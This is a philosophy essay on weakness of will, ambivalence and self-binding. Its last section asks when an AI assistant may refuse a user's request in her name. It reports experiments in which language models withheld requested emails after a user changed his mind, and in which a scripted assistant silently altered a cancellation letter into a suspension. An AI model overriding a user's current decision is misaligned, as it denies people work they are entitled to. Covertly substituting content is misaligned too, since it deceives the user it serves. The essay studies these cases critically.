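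Holton holds that a resolution includes an intention not to reconsider, which prevents this shift. Liberman objects that the temptation to watch the episode will affect that intention too. She argues that an apparent reason to pursue an end is an equally strong apparent reason to take the only sensible means to it. Nadia can't sensibly watch while intending not to, so whatever seems to her a reason to watch will also seem a reason to drop both her intention not to watch and her intention not to reconsider. Liberman suggests that a resolution should instead pair the original intention with a second-order desire. If she is right, resolutions as Holton describes them protect poorly against judgment shift, and people who make them will often fail without being akratic.

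Some of Holton's evidence comes from experiments by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could have a less preferred sweet at once or wait for the one they liked more. According to a Metapsychology review of Holton's book, children who had judged the two sweets close in value tended to think less of the preferred one when temptation was particularly strong. This gives judgment shift only limited support, because the effect appeared when the options were close to begin with, and a child could think less of a sweet without concluding that it isn't worth waiting for. Likewise, Nadia may find sleep less appealing at eleven and still judge that she should go to bed.

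Addiction seems to be an exception. According to Ginet, Holton argues that addicts typically still judge that they should resist when they give in, so they are often both akratic and breaking a resolution. If Holton is right about ordinary temptation, though, strict akrasia is less common than people's reports suggest. Someone who says "I knew I shouldn't" the next morning may be describing what she thought at other times and leaving out what she thought when she gave in.

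### How a preference can reverse with no new information

A shift like Nadia's need not come from anything she learns. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that people have a pervasive tendency towards what he calls hyperbolic discounting, which leads them to prefer smaller rewards that come sooner to larger ones that come later. A simple formula for it is

V = A / (1 + D)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay in days before it arrives, and *V* is how much it is worth to the person now. Suppose she can have a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 15, but not both. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11 and the larger one 100/16, so she prefers to wait. As the days pass, the values change:

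| Day | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | Larger |
| 5 | 8.3 | 9.1 | Larger |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 7 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Smaller |
| 10 | 50 | 16.7 | Smaller |

Her preference reverses on day 6 because of the shape of the curve, although the rewards and their dates haven't changed. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, say 10%, the larger reward would be worth about 18% more than the smaller one on both day 0 and day 10, and she would never switch. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward's value rises very steeply in the last few days before it arrives, and the smaller reward's value starts that rise first.

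Ainslie thinks people can protect themselves by treating today's choice as a prediction of what they will do later, and by making personal rules about what counts as a lapse. The same formula shows why this could work. Suppose the person will face another such choice, between 50 on day 20 and 100 on day 25, and believes that she will choose then as she chooses now. On day 7, the two small rewards are together worth 16.1 to her and the two large ones 16.4, so she prefers to wait for the large ones. By day 10 the figures are 54.5 and 22.9, so she prefers the small rewards even when she counts both choices. She therefore has a reason to commit herself before the smaller reward gets too close.

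### Someone who reverses every night

Suppose that every afternoon Nadia prefers to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven she prefers to watch. The formula describes how strongly each option attracts her, but not which one she judges best. At least three descriptions fit this pattern of preferences.

On one description, only her desires reverse. At eleven she still thinks it would be better to stop, but she watches anyway, so she is akratic every night. On another, her judgment changes with her desires. At eleven she thinks watching is better, and by breakfast she has returned to her earlier view, so she is never akratic, though she may break a resolution every night. Although her answer changes with the hour, she always has one, so she isn't ambivalent at any single moment either.

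The remaining possibility is that neither answer is settled. In the afternoon she says the early night is best, and at eleven she says the same of the episode, but each remark only reflects which wish is stronger at the time. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, discusses people who easily take up conflicting attitudes when they are hungry, stressed or exhausted, along with other cases in which opposed attitudes defeat each other. Nadia at the end of a long day could be one of these people. She would then be in Tomas's position, except that she feels the two pulls in turn rather than at once.

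Whether Nadia is akratic depends on what she thinks as she presses play. Whether she has changed her mind or is ambivalent depends on how she regards the view she doesn't currently hold. On Ginet's point about ordinary resolutions, if she has settled the matter in the afternoon, she will say then that any change of mind at eleven would be a mistake. At eleven, people in her position often say "just tonight", which makes an exception to the afternoon's judgment without rejecting it. If she criticizes the other view only in the afternoon, that suggests she has a lasting judgment that temptation temporarily displaces. But suppose that at eleven she thinks the afternoon plan was joyless and wrong, that in the afternoon she thinks the late nights are childish, and that on reflection she can't say which view to trust. Then she has no settled answer over any period longer than a day, even though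 she has a definite one whenever somebody asks.

A real change of mind differs from both because it lasts. If Nadia decides that late nights are worth the tiredness, stops making resolutions and no longer minds in the morning, she has revised her judgment. It can take several weeks to find out whether she has, and even she may not know on the first night.

### Failing clear-headedly or talking oneself round

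In a 2006 paper summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre compared two ways of breaking a resolution. A resolution typically rests on a judgment about what it will be best to do when the time comes. A person who gives in to temptation may still hold that judgment, in which case she is akratic. Or she may give up both the judgment and the resolution, having persuaded herself that the tempting option is best.

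Anyone who thinks akrasia is always irrational because judgment and action clash seems committed to judging the first person more harshly. The second person has no such clash, so on this view her only fault is that her attempt to manage herself failed, as the first person's did. McIntyre points out that this gives people a perverse incentive. If Nadia notices at eleven that she is about to watch, she can escape the more serious criticism by quickly convincing herself that sleep matters less than she thought.

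McIntyre doubts that the two failures differ so much, and thinks that, if anything, the clear-headed one is usually better. She says that when strong inclinations have already defeated a resolution, staying clear about one's reasons "can constitute a modest accomplishment". Staying clear-headed also has a practical advantage. The clear-headed Nadia still knows what she should do, and can act on it after this episode or tomorrow. If she has persuaded herself that sleep is overrated, she has no reason to stop at one episode, and the new belief may influence other decisions.

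Talking oneself round does restore agreement between what a person thinks and what she does, which is worth something. But Nadia gets that agreement by adjusting her judgment to fit an action she was going to perform anyway, when the judgment was supposed to guide the action. The comparison also applies only to rationalizing. If Nadia reopens the question at eleven and notices something true that she had missed, such as that tomorrow is a public holiday, she has improved her judgment and should act on the new one. She may find it hard to tell which she is doing, because a person who rationalizes also thinks she has found a good reason.

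Tomas can't fail in either of McIntyre's ways, because when he gives in on the third of March, he has no judgment about the evening that he could keep clearly in mind or talk himself out of. He can still be honest about giving in, for instance by admitting that he broke his plan because of the cliffhanger, or dishonest, for instance by claiming that he has now realised how valuable his evenings are.

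### Is repeated akrasia hidden ambivalence?

If Nadia went against her judgment every night for years, we might suspect that she had never really judged sleep to be best. Perhaps she says so because she thinks she ought to, and her conduct reflects a conflict she hasn't settled. On this view, a long series of seemingly akratic acts is actually ambivalence, though a single one may be real weakness of will.

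In the best-known example, from the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls that as a young man he prayed for chastity and continence, "but not yet". He explains that he was afraid God would answer too soon and cure him of a lust he wanted to satisfy rather than extinguish. He seems to be asking for something he doesn't want, or to want two incompatible things and to have chosen neither.

The young Augustine may instead have thought it best to become chaste later, in which case his life at the time didn't conflict with his judgment. Hyperbolic discounting would explain how he could keep thinking this and sincerely make the same prayer each year, since chastity that starts in a year can seem better than another year of pleasure, while chastity that starts tonight does not. Even if he didn't want to lose his desire, he may still have had a verdict on whether to act on it, just as John has decided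 against following his calling but doesn't want to lose it.

Augustine's account of his later life is evidence against the general suspicion. He says that for a long time he excused his delay by telling himself he wasn't yet certain of the truth. Then he became certain and lost that excuse, but he still put off changing his life, which he blamed on the force of habit. If we believe him, he was undecided for some years and then failed to act on what he had decided. Someone who only watched how he lived would have seen little difference between the two periods.

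Repeated failure shows that a person lacks a real judgment only if a real judgment would prevail at least now and then. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than Hare's claim that a real judgment always prevails when the person is able to act on it. But a judgment can affect a person's life without prevailing. The Stanford entry describes a dispute about addiction in which Nick Heather holds that addicts consistently act against both their present judgments and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden denies that addiction is a form of weakness of will, partly because many addicts sincerely try very hard to abstain, with an effort that would normally be enough to succeed at a task. Whether or not addiction is a form of weakness of will, it would be strange to tell a person who has repeatedly made that effort that she hasn't made up her mind.

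The suspicion is more reasonable when nothing of this kind accompanies the failures. Tenenbaum's gossiping lawyer at least had a record of keeping quiet. Someone who has never done what she calls best has no such record, though she may have other evidence, such as her efforts to stop or the arrangements she has made to avoid temptation. But if Nadia has watched past midnight for five years, has never tried to do anything about it and isn't much bothered in the morning, then Tomas's answer, "I don't know", may be more accurate for her too.

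## Whether a better judgment speaks for the person

Suppose Nadia really judges it best to sleep, and a friend offers to take her remote control home. He would be siding with her judgment against her desire to watch. But the desire is also hers, and she has acted on it all week. If her judgment is no more her own view than the desire is, the friend has only picked the side he agrees with, and he can't say he is siding with her.

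### Three accounts of what speaks for her

Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that "what she most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most. To value something is to think it good, and Watson follows Plato in holding that thinking something good is itself a source of motivation. Sometimes a person doesn't value what she desires at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. More often, a person does value what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its rank among her values warrants. Nadia's case is of this second kind, since she sees some good in watching the episode.

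Hunger, anger and fear produce desires that arise and persist regardless of what the person thinks is good. Watson says such desires are "mute on the question of what is good". A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. These values and her factual beliefs together lead her to conclusions about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls this system of values her standpoint.

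He argues that Nadia can't coherently disown all of her values. She can reject her desire to watch because of what she values, and she can reject one of her values by relying on others. If she rejected them all, she would have no position from which to reject anything. Her desire to watch gives her no such position, so it lacks the claim her judgment has to be her own view. *Acting against your better judgement* (2020) builds a similar idea into its definition, proposing that a better judgment is a judgment about what is desirable from the perspective a person takes to be the right one to have. She may be wrong about which perspective is right, but she endorses the one she judges from.

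On Frankfurt's account, a desire speaks for a person when she identifies with it. Watson objects that someone deciding what to do usually asks which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of her desires she would like to prevail. Once Nadia has concluded that sleep is better, the same reasons lead her to want her desire for sleep to prevail. This second-order desire follows from her judgment, and on Watson's view it adds no authority of its own.

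Michael Bratman, who gave the example of Sam drinking while judging it best to abstain, developed a third account in essays written mostly after 1995. He observed that plans and policies connect a person's actions over time, because she acts today on what she decided last month and expects to continue tomorrow. He emphasized policies about which desires to count as reasons when deliberating. Nadia might have a policy of giving cliffhangers no weight after eleven on a work night. On Bratman's account, such a policy speaks for her because it helps make her one continuing agent, provided that none of her other policies conflicts with it.

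Watson, Frankfurt and Bratman disagree about Aoife and the young cellist. Aoife has concluded that moving to Italy is best, but she hasn't sided with her ambition against her wish to stay. Watson would say that her conclusion speaks for her. Frankfurt would say that nothing does yet, because her will is divided, and Bratman would say that it depends on whether she has adopted a policy about how much her career should count. The cellist can't rank music and law, but she is fully committed to music. Frankfurt can say that this commitment speaks for her, and so can Bratman if it guides her deliberation. Watson has no judgment to point to, although he allows that a person's standpoint may leave some questions open.

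The cellist's case favours Bratman. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, notes that a person may have good enough reason to pursue any of several careers and simply adopt one, which then gives her reasons she didn't have before. The cellist, too, has a view before she has finished ranking the two lives. Watson conceded in 1987 that his account had been too rationalistic, since people sometimes throw themselves into things that they don't judge best. When a person does have a better judgment, though, all three accounts can usually favour it over a passing desire. People whose judgment is worse than the desire that defeats it pose a more serious challenge.

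### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has only known the principles of rural Missouri, where people treat owning a slave like owning anything else, and he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell them the truth and says the man is white.

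Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that all of Huck's reasons support his conscience, and only feelings oppose it. When Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, Huck feels sick, but it doesn't occur to him that friendship might be a reason to protect Jim. Huck therefore thinks he has acted weakly and wickedly.

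Alison McIntyre used the case in 1990 to argue that akrasia needn't be irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument, Huck based his judgment mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and left out his affection for Jim and much else that mattered. A person can overlook reasons when forming her better judgment, and she may then do what she has most reason to do while believing she is doing the opposite.

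Watson could reply that Huck's conscience was never really his own view. He describes a man brought up to avoid divorce at all costs who no longer sees any justification for staying married, but still feels guilty about divorce and may still call it wicked. Watson says this man's acculturated desire is as independent of his judgment as hunger is. But the man has a current judgment that disagrees with his upbringing. On Bennett's reading, Huck has no such judgment, since he can't conceive of any morality other than the one he learned. And if picking up a judgment from the people around her were enough to stop it being a person's own, Nadia's belief in early nights might not count as hers either.

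Another reply is that Huck had no settled judgment when he lied. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, cites a script that Twain prepared for public readings in 1895, in which Huck says on his way to betray Jim that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If so, Huck isn't akratic and is closer to Tomas, although Holton thinks he plausibly breaks two resolutions, his promise to Jim and then his decision to turn Jim in. In the published novel, however, Huck says afterwards that he "knowed very well I had done wrong". Holton suggests that "wrong" here means only what conscience calls wrong, which is much like Hare's inverted-commas reading of "ought". The line added in 1895 is good evidence of how Twain came to see Huck, but the novel also allows Bennett's reading. McIntyre's argument doesn't depend on Huck, because Holton accepts that people often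 act against a mistaken judgment and end up doing the right thing.

Many readers also think Huck's lie reflects well on him. James Montmarquet objects that Huck deserves no praise, because he doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this objection. If Huck deserves praise, something other than his judgment can show what kind of person he is, and there is more to him than the standpoint Watson describes.

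Still, Huck is a poor guide to what a friend should do for Nadia. Anyone else on the raft should have refused to help him turn Jim in, even if the judgment was clearly Huck's own, because Huck had no right to decide whether Jim went free. Bennett also doesn't think people should always trust their sympathies. He imagines a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy, she would keep hold of him, and that might well be wrong. Bennett advises people to test their principles against their sympathies and revise the principles that fail, which still leaves them with a judgment to act on.

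### Emily's doctorate

In 2000 the American philosopher Nomy Arpaly described a case in which nobody else's freedom is at stake. Emily has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. As the programme goes on she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. Every so often she reconsiders, discounts these feelings and concludes that she should carry on. But she has very good reasons to leave, since her talents don't suit the work and the people who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking that she ought to stay.

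Emily is a hard case for all three accounts. Watson would take the conclusion she keeps reaching to be her view. Bratman could point to a plan that has organised her life for years. She also seems to treat her restlessness as interference, so Frankfurt would have trouble saying that she identifies with her wish to leave. Yet leaving is the wiser course, and according to Arpaly it is also the rational one, because it fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying does. Emily doesn't know this and may be unable to explain what she has done. Arpaly writes that a person's best judgment "is just another belief", and that a theory of rationality shouldn't give it a special place.

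Arpaly is making a claim about how to assess what people do, not recommending akrasia. *acting rationally* (2019), a blog post about her article, quotes her denying that she advises anyone to act against their best judgment. Such advice would be odd to follow, because if Emily became convinced that she should leave, leaving would no longer go against her judgment. Arpaly's conclusion is also comparative. In a passage from her later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, which *Rational Akrasia* (2009) reproduces, she says that in some cases following one's best judgment would be significantly irrational and acting akratically "only trivially so".

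The comparison is convincing in Emily's case, but the phrase "just another belief" goes too far. Her judgment about the doctorate is meant to take account of the rest of what she thinks and wants, unlike her belief that the library closes at ten. The judgment can be as mistaken as any other belief, and here it is mistaken because she left out the evidence of her own unhappiness. But she has to make a judgment of this kind to know what all her reasons together support.

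If the whole of a person's beliefs and desires speaks for her, somebody has to work out what the whole favours. Arpaly can stipulate the answer because she invented Emily. A friend of a real student would have to guess, and he might easily mistake his own low opinion of chemistry for her deepest wish. Nadia's friend could make the same kind of mistake in deciding whether her love of stories or her love of order is the real Nadia.

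### A fault in reasoning, and what it leaves open

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Arpaly and McIntyre have changed the question. Even if Emily does the right thing, she has concluded that her reasons favour staying and then left anyway. They hold that going against one's own conclusion is a fault in how one reasons, whatever the merits of the action. It breaks Davidson's principle of continence. McIntyre later gave this point more weight. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2006 she implicitly criticised her earlier work for neglecting the procedural side of rationality and treating "rational" as though it meant "what one has most reason to do".

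The reply seems right about Emily. If she said, "I should stay, but that's only one of my beliefs, so I'm leaving," she would not have explained why she was leaving. As long as she holds the judgment, she can't treat it as only one of her beliefs, because it is her own answer to the question of whether she should stay.

But Emily's fault lies in a mismatch between what she concludes and what she does, and she could have avoided it in two ways. She could have stayed, or she could have taken her misery seriously and concluded that she should leave. The mismatch alone doesn't show that her judgment was correct. Under Davidson's principle, Emily should act on her judgment, but it doesn't follow that she should keep that judgment after honestly reconsidering it.

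Emily's friend can think that she is wrong about the doctorate and hope that she leaves without being inconsistent, because he never concluded that she should stay. The procedural reply explains why Emily can't coherently ignore her own judgment, but it gives other people no reason to support that judgment.

### When the will is on the other side

Siding with a person's judgment doesn't always lend her strength she lacks, because she may be using her strength to act against that judgment. Yao describes such a case. Tom Sawyer dares his well-behaved cousin Mary to steal a pie that Aunt Polly has left to cool. Mary knows it would be wrong and doesn't even want the pie, but Tom taunts her until she resolves to take it. Although she is afraid and feels guilty, she takes a deep breath, runs past the window and snatches it.

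Huck feels he is giving in when he protects Jim, whereas Mary has to steel herself to act against her judgment and overcome feelings that support it. Like Carl when he makes himself jump from the plane, she is both strong-willed and akratic. Yao counts strength of will as an executive virtue, a trait like diligence or efficiency that helps people carry out their aims, whether or not those aims are good. Mary deserves blame for the theft, but we may still admire her determination.

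That determination is as much Mary's own as her judgment is. Her judgment opposes the theft, but she formed a plan and made a real effort to carry it out. One could answer that she was weak in another way, because she gave in to Tom, and Yao allows that people like Mary may yield too easily to peer pressure. This makes the plan look less like her own, but the same answer wouldn't apply to someone who dared herself to steal.

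Yao also discusses McIntyre's example of a newlywed who has resolved not to look at attractive strangers but catches herself glancing at one on the bus. McIntyre says that to call her weak-willed is "to choose sides", because it faults the glance rather than an overscrupulous resolution. Yao prefers a description that leaves open which is at fault. On her account, a person is weak-willed when she is worse than a normal adult at withstanding the pleasures and pains that get in the way of what she is trying to do, and we can call her weak-willed without endorsing her aim. A friend trying to help could then agree that the newlywed had failed by her own standards and still think the resolution silly.

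### Answering for oneself and being right

Suppose Emily is still in the programme and asks a friend, who is sure she should leave, to read a chapter of her thesis. If her claim on his help depended on her being right, he would have no reason to read it. But when people ask Emily why she is still doing chemistry, she answers with her judgment, and she can give reasons for it, listen to objections and withdraw it. She can't defend or withdraw her restlessness in this way, though it may be excellent evidence that she is wrong.

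Scanlon refines this idea and limits it. He says that to criticize someone morally is to ask her to explain her reasons and to justify what she did or make amends. He thinks people are also answerable for some spontaneous reactions, including ones they reject. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them whenever he makes plans. She could reasonably regret that he needs the reminder, since his forgetting is also part of what he is like. Similarly, Emily can't disown her restlessness just because she disagrees with it. But one reason Scanlon gives for holding people answerable for such reactions is that the reactions should ideally respond to their considered judgment. So Emily still uses her judgment when she has to answer for something else, such as her restlessness.

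This authority is more modest than the one Arpaly rejects. She denies that a person's best judgment has any special role in making an action rational. One can agree with her and still hold that Emily gets to decide what happens to her doctorate, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that her doctor correctly believes would help. The friend can tell Emily he thinks she is mistaken and ask why she gives her unhappiness so little weight. But he can't replace her conclusion with his own and call it her view, even if his is better.

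A reason of this kind covers only what is Emily's to decide, so nobody would have had such a reason to help Huck turn Jim in. Serious enough harm to Emily might also outweigh it. Within those limits, the reason can hold even if she is wrong. If she walks out on Tuesday and tells her friend that evening that she still thinks she should finish, he has some reason to help her write to the department, even though he thinks she was right to leave. If by Saturday she has decided that she was right to leave, he no longer has that reason.

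## Why only the akratic user has a verdict an AI could side with

Suppose Nadia and Tomas each have an AI assistant that controls the television, and at eleven each tells it to play the next episode. Each assistant could play it, or refuse and explain that its user really thinks sleep is better. That explanation would be true of Nadia, who judges sleep to be better even as she asks for the episode, but false of Tomas, who has never concluded that either option is better.

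This difference supports an argument about when a helper can oppose someone's request and still claim to be on her side:

1. An assistant can act against a person's present request in her own name only if she has a verdict against that request.
2. An akratic user has such a verdict.
3. An ambivalent user has no such verdict.
4. So an assistant that backs one side of an ambivalent user's conflict against his request supplies its own view.

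Acting in someone's name, in this sense, means justifying what one does by what she herself thinks. An assistant can refuse a request on other grounds, such as harm to a third party, and then it doesn't need the user's agreement. The argument therefore shows only that the assistant couldn't present refusing Tomas as loyalty to him, not that refusing him would be wrong. The view it supplied might come from its developer or a health guideline, but it wouldn't be his.

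The assistant can play the episode without taking a side. Tomas asked for it, and the assistant can comply without holding that watching is better, just as a waiter can bring a dessert without recommending it. But if the next episode started automatically, the company that chose this default would have favoured watching before Tomas had asked for anything.

### Whether the verdict is still hers

An akratic user by definition holds a verdict against her own request, so premise 2 is true of every akratic user. But an assistant could easily be wrong about who is akratic, since it may have only what Nadia said at four o'clock. By eleven, temptation may have shifted her judgment, or she may have learned that tomorrow is a holiday and sensibly changed her mind. Either way, she now thinks it best to watch, and an assistant that refused on the basis of her verdict would be relying on one she no longer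 holds.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied how language models respond when a user's instruction departs from what he said earlier. Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months before. In two versions, the executive ended up standing by the removal, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the third, he came to regret it, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Yang ran each version fifteen times per model, for a total of 270 requests.

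Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the requested text in 4 of its 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang sent five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the models that held back were reacting to the history and not to the request alone. In 49 cases a model withheld the text and challenged the decision or asked for an explanation, and in 44 of those it cited the executive's earlier statements or commitments.

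These models sided with something the executive had said, but he had given no sign that he still believed it. He offered no reason for his reversal, so a question about it would have been understandable. But as far as a model could tell, he had changed his mind, unlike Nadia, who was asking for one thing while judging another to be better.

A long record of what Nadia says in the afternoons is still evidence of what she thinks at eleven. It gives the assistant a reason to suspect she is akratic, and perhaps to ask her. How well anyone can infer akrasia from what she says and does is a separate problem.

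### Reminding, delaying and refusing

Even if Nadia still judges it best to sleep, she may not want the assistant to enforce that judgment. She could consistently think it best to go to bed by choice, second best to watch, and worst to go to bed because the assistant locked her out of her own television. A refusal would then bring about the outcome she ranks lowest.

Reminding her requires the least justification. The assistant could say, "At four you wanted to be asleep by now. Do you still want the episode?" The reminder is true whether she is akratic or has changed her mind, and she can correct it either way.

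Delaying the episode goes further, because a delay can change what a person prefers. On the hyperbolic formula, a person prefers a reward of 50 today to one of 100 in five days, which is worth only 16.7 to her now. If she has to wait three days for the smaller reward, its value falls to 12.5 and she prefers the larger one. A short wait before the episode could change Nadia's preferences in the same way, bringing her desires closer to her judgment. It would also make sleep relatively more attractive to Tomas. Since he has no verdict in favour of sleep, an assistant that imposed the wait for this purpose would be taking a side.

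Even a mild intervention can have a large effect. In another experiment, Yang recruited 360 American adults who had used an AI chat tool. In an invented scenario, each participant managed an investment in a startup and wrote a letter with an AI assistant to win over other investors. After the lead investor withdrew money, the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to different versions.

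When the assistant just drafted the letter, 88.3% of participants sent it. When it challenged the decision before drafting, between 46.8% and 59.6% did, depending on how it framed the challenge. In another group, which was only offered a choice between hearing the assistant's view and going ahead, 60.7% sent the letter. Everyone in these groups could get the letter at once by repeating the instruction. The extra step may have put some people off regardless of its content, and nobody had real money at stake. Still, the result is a reason to think a reminder can influence users even when they can dismiss it.

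The remaining group received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and the assistant didn't mention the change. Of these 60 participants, 45 sent the altered letter, and 11 of them said afterwards they wanted to cancel. On average, participants rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had complied.

An assistant could treat Nadia similarly by falsely claiming that the next episode wasn't available yet. She would get to sleep, which she judges best, but the assistant could hardly claim to be acting in her name. She couldn't tell it that she had changed her mind, or that she would rather make her own mistakes, because she wouldn't know that it had opposed her. A reminder or an open refusal would at least let her object.

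### Ulysses contracts

A person can also ask others in advance to enforce her judgment, a request she doesn't make just by holding it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast before their ship passes the Sirens, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person similarly asks others to hold her to a plan and to disregard a later request to abandon it. Some people with recurring mental illness use one to ask for treatment that they expect to refuse when they become ill.

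Suppose Nadia tells the assistant at four, "Play nothing after eleven tonight, even if I ask." She has told it what to do and which of her instructions to follow if they conflict. This goes further than judging that sleep is better, or making a resolution, which would have committed only herself. If the assistant refuses her request at eleven, it is following an order she gave in anticipation of that request.

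The earlier instruction doesn't prevail just because it came first. Yang's executive also spoke earlier, but he never told the model how to treat a change of mind. Yang contrasts cases like the executive's with a programmer's public report about an assistant. The programmer wanted to learn how to structure the software himself, so he told the assistant at the start of the project not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete section, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. His delight suggests he still stood by the rule, but the assistant already had permission to decline because he had set that rule.

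If Nadia still judges it best to sleep, the contract matches her present verdict, and the assistant's claim to act in her name is as strong as it could be. If temptation has shifted her judgment, she has no present verdict against watching, so the assistant relies on a past verdict and on her instruction to keep following it. This seems legitimate when she foresaw the shift and wanted protection from it, but it fits premise 1 only loosely, because on a natural reading that premise requires a verdict she holds now.

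A real change of mind is harder to accommodate. If Nadia has just learned that tomorrow is a holiday, the reason for her instruction is gone, and a sensible friend would let her watch. But someone who wants another episode may also invent a reason, and the assistant may not be able to check it. She can reduce the problem by choosing the terms of her instruction carefully. For example, she could tell the assistant to refuse for fifteen minutes and then obey, or to give way if her first meeting has moved. Without such terms, the assistant has to guess how firmly she meant to bind herself, and the more she stands to lose by being held to the plan, the less firmly it should assume she meant it.

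Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a weaker kind of advance permission, in which developers would offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify its objections, and the user could always overrule it. Someone who picks the coach has asked for arguments, and probably for reminders, but hasn't made a Ulysses contract, because the assistant must still follow her latest instruction.

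### What an undecided person may have decided

Premise 3 is true of Tomas's choice between sleeping and watching, but he may have settled other things that a helper could respect. In one version of the case, he tossed a coin and resolved to be asleep by eleven every night in March. He has no verdict that sleep is better, but he has made a decision, and deference covers decisions as well as verdicts. On the third of March, the assistant can remind him of his plan on his behalf. If he has also told it to hold him to the plan, it can refuse him the episode.

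Premise 1 is therefore too narrow. It should require the person's own verdict or decision, including one she made earlier and asked others to uphold. The assistant still has to describe the decision accurately. It could truthfully tell Tomas that he wanted to find out what a month of early nights was like, but not that he knows sleep is better for him.

Tomas may also judge that sleeping at eleven and watching one more episode are both better than watching until three in the morning, without being able to rank the first two. So if he asks for one more episode at eleven, the assistant has no judgment of his to side with. If he asks for another at half past one, still thinking that he should have stopped, he is akratic about that request, and the assistant can side with his judgment as it could with Nadia's.

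Or he may have a view about how to decide, such as that he shouldn't settle the question late at night, when he is tired and the series is on the screen. If he tells the assistant at midnight to delete his bedtime alarm for good, it can point out that he didn't want to make lasting changes at that hour. But that view doesn't determine what he should do tonight. When he asks for the episode, the assistant would have a decision of his to uphold only if he had added a temporary rule, such as going to bed on time until he had made up his mind.

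Doubt is different from any of these commitments. If Tomas says, "I don't know, maybe I should sleep. Oh, just play it," his hesitation shows that he sees some reason to sleep, which was never in question. His hesitation may be a good reason for the assistant to ask whether he is sure, but it isn't a reason to refuse.

One of Yang's results suggests that a model may be more likely to resist a user who expresses doubt. In one version of the conversation about Alex, the executive firmly defended the removal. In another he wavered, though he tended to return to the same view. Kimi K2.6 supplied the reinstatement email in 8 of 15 runs after the firm conversation and in 4 of 15 after the wavering one. Yang concludes that visible uncertainty increased intervention for some models. With so few runs, chance could explain a difference of this size, and GLM-5 supplied the email 10 times in one version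 and 9 in the other. If the effect is real, Kimi K2.6 opposed the user more often when he had a less settled view for it to defer to.

### The "as judged by themselves" standard

Even in its wider form, premise 1 requires a verdict or decision that the person has reached. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* uses a less demanding standard, which is that nudges should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". A nudge is a change in how options are presented that influences people's choices without removing any option, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter.

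Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that no one need have actually made these judgments. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If the judgment of such an improved person is enough, an assistant could act in Tomas's name by working out what an improved Tomas would choose.

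This is plausible in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing are making a mistake by their own standards. If Tomas asks to rent an episode that is free on a service he already pays for, the assistant can safely point him to the free one. He may never have compared the two, but nobody doubts that he would prefer the free one, because that follows from things he already wants.

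Infante and colleagues object to extending this method to choices where nothing comparable fixes the answer. They imagine a man named Joe who picks whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings and values but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to conclude that either is better overall. If so, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he takes whichever is displayed more prominently. Thaler and Sunstein's method requires him to have a definite preference, and Infante and colleagues say it therefore assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside each person's psychology.

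Nadia would turn the screen off if she had complete self-control, because she already judges that she should. Tomas could have just as much self-control and still not know what to do, and more information might not settle the question for him either. An assistant that claimed to know what he would choose if he were perfectly rational would probably be adding its own ranking.

Infante and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why inconsistency alone doesn't reveal the right answer. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple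 or the chocolate bar was the mistake. Similarly, an assistant can't tell which of Nadia's answers to follow just because she gives different ones at four and at eleven.

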